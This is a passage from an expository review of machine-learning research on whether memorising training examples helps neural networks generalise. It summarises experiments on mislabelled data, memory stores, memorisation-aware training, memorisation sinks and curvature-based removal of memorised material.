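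One task was to add two four-digit numbers. The training data had 40,000 sums, 2,000 of them with a wrong answer that differed from the right one in every digit. For example, it might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The other task was to answer two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data stated the single facts in ordinary sentences, for example that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It also contained 6,400 two-hop questions with answers, 320 of which were wrong.

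The addition model learned the rule first. By step 4,000 it gave the right first digit for nearly all the sums it had seen only with wrong answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers instead, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still solving nearly all new sums. The two-hop model developed similarly, though it never answered all the mislabelled questions correctly before memorising them. Du and colleagues don't claim that generalisation always comes first, and cite grokking as a counterexample.

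After the addition model had memorised wrong answers, it apparently still worked out much of the sum and then replaced the result in its last layer. Du and colleagues converted the model's internal state into a prediction after each layer. Just before the last layer, the prediction had the right first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. After the last layer, it had the memorised wrong digit nearly every time.

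To test whether recall needed this reasoning, they used the two-hop task. To answer a new question about the crush of Adam's mentor, the model must work out that the mentor is Drew. It could repeat a memorised wrong answer without identifying Drew, because it could store the answer to the whole question.

Du and colleagues removed the information about the middle person from the model's internal state. They trained a linear classifier to identify that person, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10% of the time. As controls, they deleted either a random direction or the average direction for all the middle people. Removing the middle person substantially reduced the probability of the memorised wrong answers, especially in one of the early layers, so the model was using the middle person to recall answers that had nothing to do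 with that person. The removal did even more damage to correct answers on new questions.

When Du and colleagues disabled the attention components that carry particular parts of a question, correct reasoning generally suffered more than recall. The smaller effect on recall suggests that the memories also relied on other information. If each memory draws on several parts of the question, losing one part would weaken it without erasing it.

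In the addition model, the researchers could see how memorising a wrong answer changed the general mechanism. The training data gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorised this answer, one of its neurons responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it still responded to most of these, but its response to 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier responses throughout a higher layer, the model lost much of its ability to recall the wrong answers, while its performance on new sums hardly changed. This also helps explain why a small number of wrong labels did little harm, since each required only a small exception to the general rule.

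In these models, memorisation depended on generalisation, the reverse of the scaffolding claim. But networks don't always need a general rule to memorise. The image classifiers that fitted purely random labels had no such rule to build on. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the model had already learned to find the middle person when it began to memorise, and reusing that step may have been the easiest way to fit the wrong answers.

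The two-hop reasoning relied on stored facts. The model used the fact that Drew is Adam's mentor both to answer new questions and to recall answers that contradicted its reasoning.

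## What happens when memorisation is increased, blocked or removed

Du and colleagues disrupted a model's reasoning and measured the effect on its memory. To learn whether memorisation causes better generalisation, researchers instead have to change how much a model memorises and measure how well it generalises.

### Adding pressure to memorise

Zhang and Emami increase the pressure to memorise by raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in their adjustable loss. They trained six language models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, and tested them on five question-answering benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained the models repeatedly on 50 questions and their answers, and kept 950 other questions out of the training data.

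Accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of $\alpha$, for every model and benchmark. The smallest model gained about 10 points on average and the largest about 21. Accuracy on the unseen questions barely changed; for example, the smallest model went from 43.6% to 43.1% on one set of science questions.

This supports the harmlessness claim, at least for memorisation beyond what ordinary training produces. It is only weak evidence against the coverage claim, because a gain of 20 points on 50 questions is just ten more correct answers. Even if each of those ten had led the model to answer one more unseen question correctly, accuracy on the 950 unseen questions would have risen by only about a point.

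One drawback of the extra pressure was that the smaller GPT-2 model's continuations of the same prompt became more alike, with their average word overlap rising from 0.37 to 0.53.

One of Zhang and Emami's checks is also puzzling. It compares perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on unseen and seen examples. A model that memorises the seen text should predict it better than the unseen text, so stronger memorisation should widen the gap. The gap instead shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as $\alpha$ rose, and they take this as a sign of stronger memorisation.

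### Adding a store of past errors

Another way to increase memorisation is to attach a memory to a trained network without changing the network. In *ResMem*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) first train a network as usual, then record its error on every training example, meaning the right answer minus the network's predicted probabilities. For a new case, they find the stored examples that the network represents most similarly to it, average their errors, and add the result to the network's prediction.

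Suppose the network thinks that a new photograph of a rose is probably a poppy. Its three nearest neighbours in the store are two roses and a poppy, and the network had given all three the same probabilities as the new photograph:

| | Rose | Poppy | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction for the new photograph | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Stored error for each of the two roses | +0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
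| Stored error for the poppy | −0.40 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average stored error | +0.27 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Final score | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The answer changes from poppy to rose, a correction that the method also made on a real photograph.

On CIFAR-100, the store raised the test accuracy of a very small network from 56.5% to 59.7%. It corrected the network's wrong predictions on 5.9% of the test images but introduced errors on 2.7%. It also raised a small language model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 38.0% to 40.9%, slightly above that of the next larger model without a store. A still larger model gained less, from 44.8% to 45.6%.

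Yang and colleagues prove that such a store can remove errors that no amount of ordinary training would. Suppose the true rule is $y=x$, but the model can only learn $y=0.5x$. At $x=2.1$ it predicts 1.05. If the store contains an example at $x=2$, where the model's prediction was too low by 1, adding 1 gives a corrected prediction of 2.05, close to the true 2.1. As the training set grows, the nearest stored example gets closer and the remaining error shrinks to zero. With many input variables, the error shrinks slowly because even the nearest example is usually far away.

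This is direct evidence for the coverage claim. The network is the same with and without the store, so the gain can't come from longer training or anything else the network learned. But the method can't help a network that already fits its training data perfectly, because there are no errors to store. The store is also large. For CIFAR-100 it holds 3.2 million numbers (64 for each of 50,000 images), while the network has only about 68,000 parameters. And the experiment averaged over 53 neighbours, about a tenth of the number of images in each class, so part of the gain may come from local averages rather than individual memories.

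The store cannot act as scaffolding, because it is added after the network has finished learning. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead built a memory into a language model from the start. At each token, the model uses the last few tokens to look up a stored vector in a huge table. It can then retrieve information about a phrase such as "New York City" without working out its meaning over several layers. The model learns the table's contents during training, and learns to ignore entries that don't fit the context.

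They compared this model with one that had the same number of parameters, 27 billion, and used the same computation per token. The table raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.4 points and on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, by 5.0. They think the gains come from the table freeing the early layers from reconstructing common phrases, leaving more of the network for reasoning.

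In smaller models, results were best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that are not used for any one token. When the table got more than about 60%, the model did worse than one without a table. The table's entries are for phrases that may occur in thousands of documents, so most of them would have low memorisation scores. The experiment therefore suggests that storage can support reasoning, but not that storing individual training examples does.

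### When memorised exceptions hide the rule

Memorisation can also stop a network from learning a rule that it would otherwise have learned. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, illustrate this with cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
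| Cows | 450 | 50 |
| Camels | 50 | 450 |

If a network looks only at the background, it labels 900 of the images correctly. If the other 100 had no distinguishing feature except the animal, the network could fit them only by learning what cows and camels look like. It would then also recognise new ones on any background.

Real photographs contain other details, such as a particular fence post, that the network can use to memorise the 100 exceptions. It now labels all 1,000 photographs correctly and its training loss is close to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn about the animals. On 1,000 new photographs in which each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds, it labels only about 500 correctly.

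Bayat and colleagues tested how memorisation affects generalisation by training a model on artificial data. Each example had one number for the animal and one for the background. In one version, each example also had many random numbers that were unique to it. The background matched the label 90% of the time, and they made its number five times larger so that the model would learn it first. Without the random numbers, the model started with the background, then switched to the animal and generalised well. With them, it memorised the training examples whose background didn't match the label and failed on new examples of that kind.

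They also prove this for a linear model. As the training set grows, the model's accuracy on new cases approaches 100% if the examples have no individual details, but with enough of these details it answers according to the background almost every time. The proof requires the details of different examples to overlap very little, so that the model can memorise one exception without disturbing its answers on the others.

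### Taking away the incentive to use the cue

To prevent this, Bayat and colleagues developed memorisation-aware training. They first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, and have each predict the labels of the half it hasn't seen. These networks can't have memorised those examples, so they get most of the exceptions wrong. The main network then trains on

$$\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)+\ln p_{\text{held-out}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),\,y\big)$$

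where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $f(x)$ contains the main network's scores for the possible labels, and $p_{\text{held-out}}$ contains the label probabilities derived from the auxiliary networks. The added term already includes whatever one can predict from the background, so the main network gains nothing by learning it again.

In the example, suppose the auxiliary networks give 90% to the animal that usually goes with the background. The table shows the total loss over the 1,000 photographs for a main network that knows nothing and for one that also gives 90% to that animal:

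| | Main network knows nothing | Main network uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 693 | 325 |
| Memorisation-aware training | 325 | 452 |

Ordinary training rewards the network for using the background, but memorisation-aware training penalises it for doing so, because it would count the same evidence twice and become far too confident in the wrong answer on the 100 exceptions. To get the total loss below 325, the network has to learn something else, and the animals' appearance helps with all 1,000 photographs.

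Bayat and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with misleading cues of this kind. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water. The table gives accuracy on all test cases and on the group where the model did worst, such as water birds on land. The researchers used group labels to decide when to stop training, but not in the training itself.

| Dataset | Ordinary: all cases | Ordinary: worst group | Memorisation-aware: all cases | Memorisation-aware: worst group |
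|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (portraits) | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose in every dataset, by 43 points for the portraits. Overall accuracy fell in three of the four datasets, probably because the misleading cue still predicts the correct label most of the time. Two other methods did slightly better on the worst group in Waterbirds.

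Estimated memorisation scores also fell, especially for birds on unusual backgrounds. This doesn't prove that less memorisation caused the improvement, because the score for a photograph of a water bird on land falls automatically once the network can recognise the bird from other photographs. The artificial data give better evidence, because the researchers changed only whether the model had anything to memorise with. The random numbers also made the inputs noisier, but a model given memorisation-aware training still learned the right rule from the same noisy data, so noise alone can't explain the failure.

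Individual details can also help a model generalise. In another experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit noisy points on a curve almost exactly. A model whose inputs contained no individual details had to bend its curve through every point, and predicted badly between them. A model given weak details used them to absorb the noise and learned the true curve well, so its overfitting was benign. A model given details ten times stronger relied on them too much and learned the true curve only partly, which shows that the range of helpful strengths can be narrow.

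### Blocking or isolating memories

The simplest way to block memorisation is to stop training before the model starts to memorise, which works if the model generalises first. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that this happens in diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. Even models large enough to memorise their training data got better at producing new material before they began to copy. With larger training sets, copying began only after the models had fully learned to generalise, so copying can't have made generalisation possible in these models.

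Researchers can try to confine what a network memorises during training to particular neurons, then switch those neurons off. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) kept some neurons active for every image and others only for particular images. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. Switching off the image-specific neurons after training cut the share of these wrong labels that the network reproduced from 99% to 3%, with only a minor effect on its accuracy on the correctly labelled training images. The correctly labelled images that it then got wrong were atypical or ambiguous, the kind that Feldman's theory predicts a network will memorise.

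Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied the idea to language models. In their small experiments, a model saw 20,000 short children's stories once each and another 100 stories 128 times each. After ordinary training, they tried to find and remove the neurons that stored the repeated stories. This damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing memorised strings of random tokens did. An ordinary story shares words and grammar with the others, so the model apparently stores it using many of the same components it uses for language in general.

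They then tried to keep memories separate from the beginning by restricting the gradients, so that repeated stories updated only one set of neurons (the memory neurons) and the other stories updated only the rest (the general neurons). The model learned more slowly and ended up predicting new stories worse, even with all its neurons working, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memory neurons made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew as training went on.

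The second failure happens because both sets of neurons are active whenever the model reads anything. Suppose the right output for an ordinary sentence is 10, and the memory neurons contribute 3. The general neurons then learn to contribute 7. Removing the memory neurons leaves an output of 7, although the general neurons would have learned to produce 10 if trained alone. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

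Their solution lets every story update the shared neurons, which make up 70% of the neurons in the layers concerned. The other 30% are "memorisation sinks". Each story activates the same selection of sinks every time it appears in training. Details of one story stored in the shared neurons tend to disappear as the model trains on others. Details stored in the sinks last longer, because most other stories leave those sinks inactive. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on any particular sink, since each sink is usually inactive.

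With all the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. The ordinary model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. Removing the sinks raised the loss on those stories to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In larger tests, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and mostly web text, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between repeated and new stories.

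Repetition therefore improved the model's general ability, and the benefit remained after the model lost much of what it had memorised. This counts against the idea that the benefit came from looking up stored stories, although the memories weren't completely gone. The result fits the scaffolding claim, but it fits equally well with the view that repetition gave the model more practice with stories and it memorised some of them as a side effect.

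Late in training, the shared neurons got worse at predicting the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that these neurons may have memorised parts of the stories at first and lost them later. This would fit the idea that memorisation is a temporary scaffold, but networks can forget what they memorised whether or not it was ever useful.

### What a model loses with its memories

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorised material from normally trained models without first identifying the memorised texts. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction.

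Suppose one weight direction matters only for reciting a single text out of 10,000, where its curvature is 100, and another matters a little for every text, with a curvature of 1. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 0.01 and the second still has 1. Directions that many texts share therefore stand out, and those that serve only a few look almost flat. The method splits each weight matrix into components and estimates each one's average curvature as

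$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the layer's inputs vary in the component's input direction, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds in its output direction. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest values, until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

They applied this to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model:

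| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting memorised historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School mathematics problems in words | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
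| Evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" | 76.4% | 81.2% |

On a wider set of tests, the model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with the source supplied. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

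The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among stored facts, recall of rare ones fell most. Accuracy at naming who runs a company fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact hardly changed.

The deleted components may contain more than memories, so these results don't establish that arithmetic needs memorisation and logic doesn't. Merullo and colleagues point out that exact calculation might require precise, rarely used structure that isn't memorised. A comparison method in the same study supports this caution, because it cut recitation of the training passages to 6% while the model kept 98% of its trivia score and 90% of its score on the mathematics problems. However, that method may have removed less, since the model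 could still recite 60% of the quotations and often produced strings of nonsense when given text it had memorised.

Removing memorisation can improve generalisation when the memorised labels are wrong. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random. Deleting low-curvature components cut its accuracy on the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, although it had only seen them with random labels. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had learned what the images showed, but the memorised labels had been interfering with its predictions.

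### Needed during learning or afterwards

Experiments that remove memorised material only after training cannot settle the scaffolding claim, even if the removal is perfect. A model that reasons just as well without that material might still have needed it while learning to reason, just as a stone arch needs a wooden frame during construction but stands once builders take the frame away.

To tell the explanations apart, one has to know what happens when memorisation never takes place as well as what happens when someone removes it later:

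| Role of memorisation | If blocked during learning | If removed after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples help directly (coverage) | no gain | the gain disappears |
| Storing them prepares later learning (scaffolding) | no gain | the gain remains |
| It only accompanies the gain | the gain still appears | the gain remains |

Removing memorisation after training can distinguish coverage from scaffolding and mere accompaniment, but it gives the same result for the last two. The end of grokking doesn't separate them either, because the memorised answers would lose their role whether or not they had helped the network find the rule.

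Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally for studying models while they train. They say analysing a finished model may explain why it gives a certain answer, but not why it developed that behaviour. In their view, explaining the development requires researchers to predict how training will go and intervene in it.

A direct test of scaffolding could use memorisation sinks in two phases of training. In the first, a model memorises a set of texts in its sinks. In the second, copies of the model learn a different ability, such as a kind of reasoning whose answers the memorised texts don't contain. All the copies have the same data and number of updates, but the experimenter removes the sinks at different times:

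- One copy keeps its sinks throughout.
- Another loses them before the second phase.
- A third loses them after the second phase.
- A control copy keeps its sinks but loses an equal number of other neurons before the second phase.

If memories act as scaffolding, the copy that loses them early should learn the new ability more slowly or less well than the first copy and the control. The copy that loses them late should keep the ability. If all the copies do equally well, the memories made no difference to learning the ability.

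Sinks normally switch on only for their own texts, so they would be inactive during the second phase. The experimenter would have to activate them for some of the new examples, chosen at random, so that the model could use the memories without its other neurons coming to depend on them. The experimenter would also have to test recitation again at the end, because Merullo and colleagues warn that further training can bring removed memories back.

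This design would still miss any help that memorising gave during the first phase, while the shared neurons were learning alongside the sinks. Testing for that requires preventing memorisation from the start without reducing the amount of training, for example by rewording each text every time it is repeated, much as Sheikh varied the solutions to each problem.
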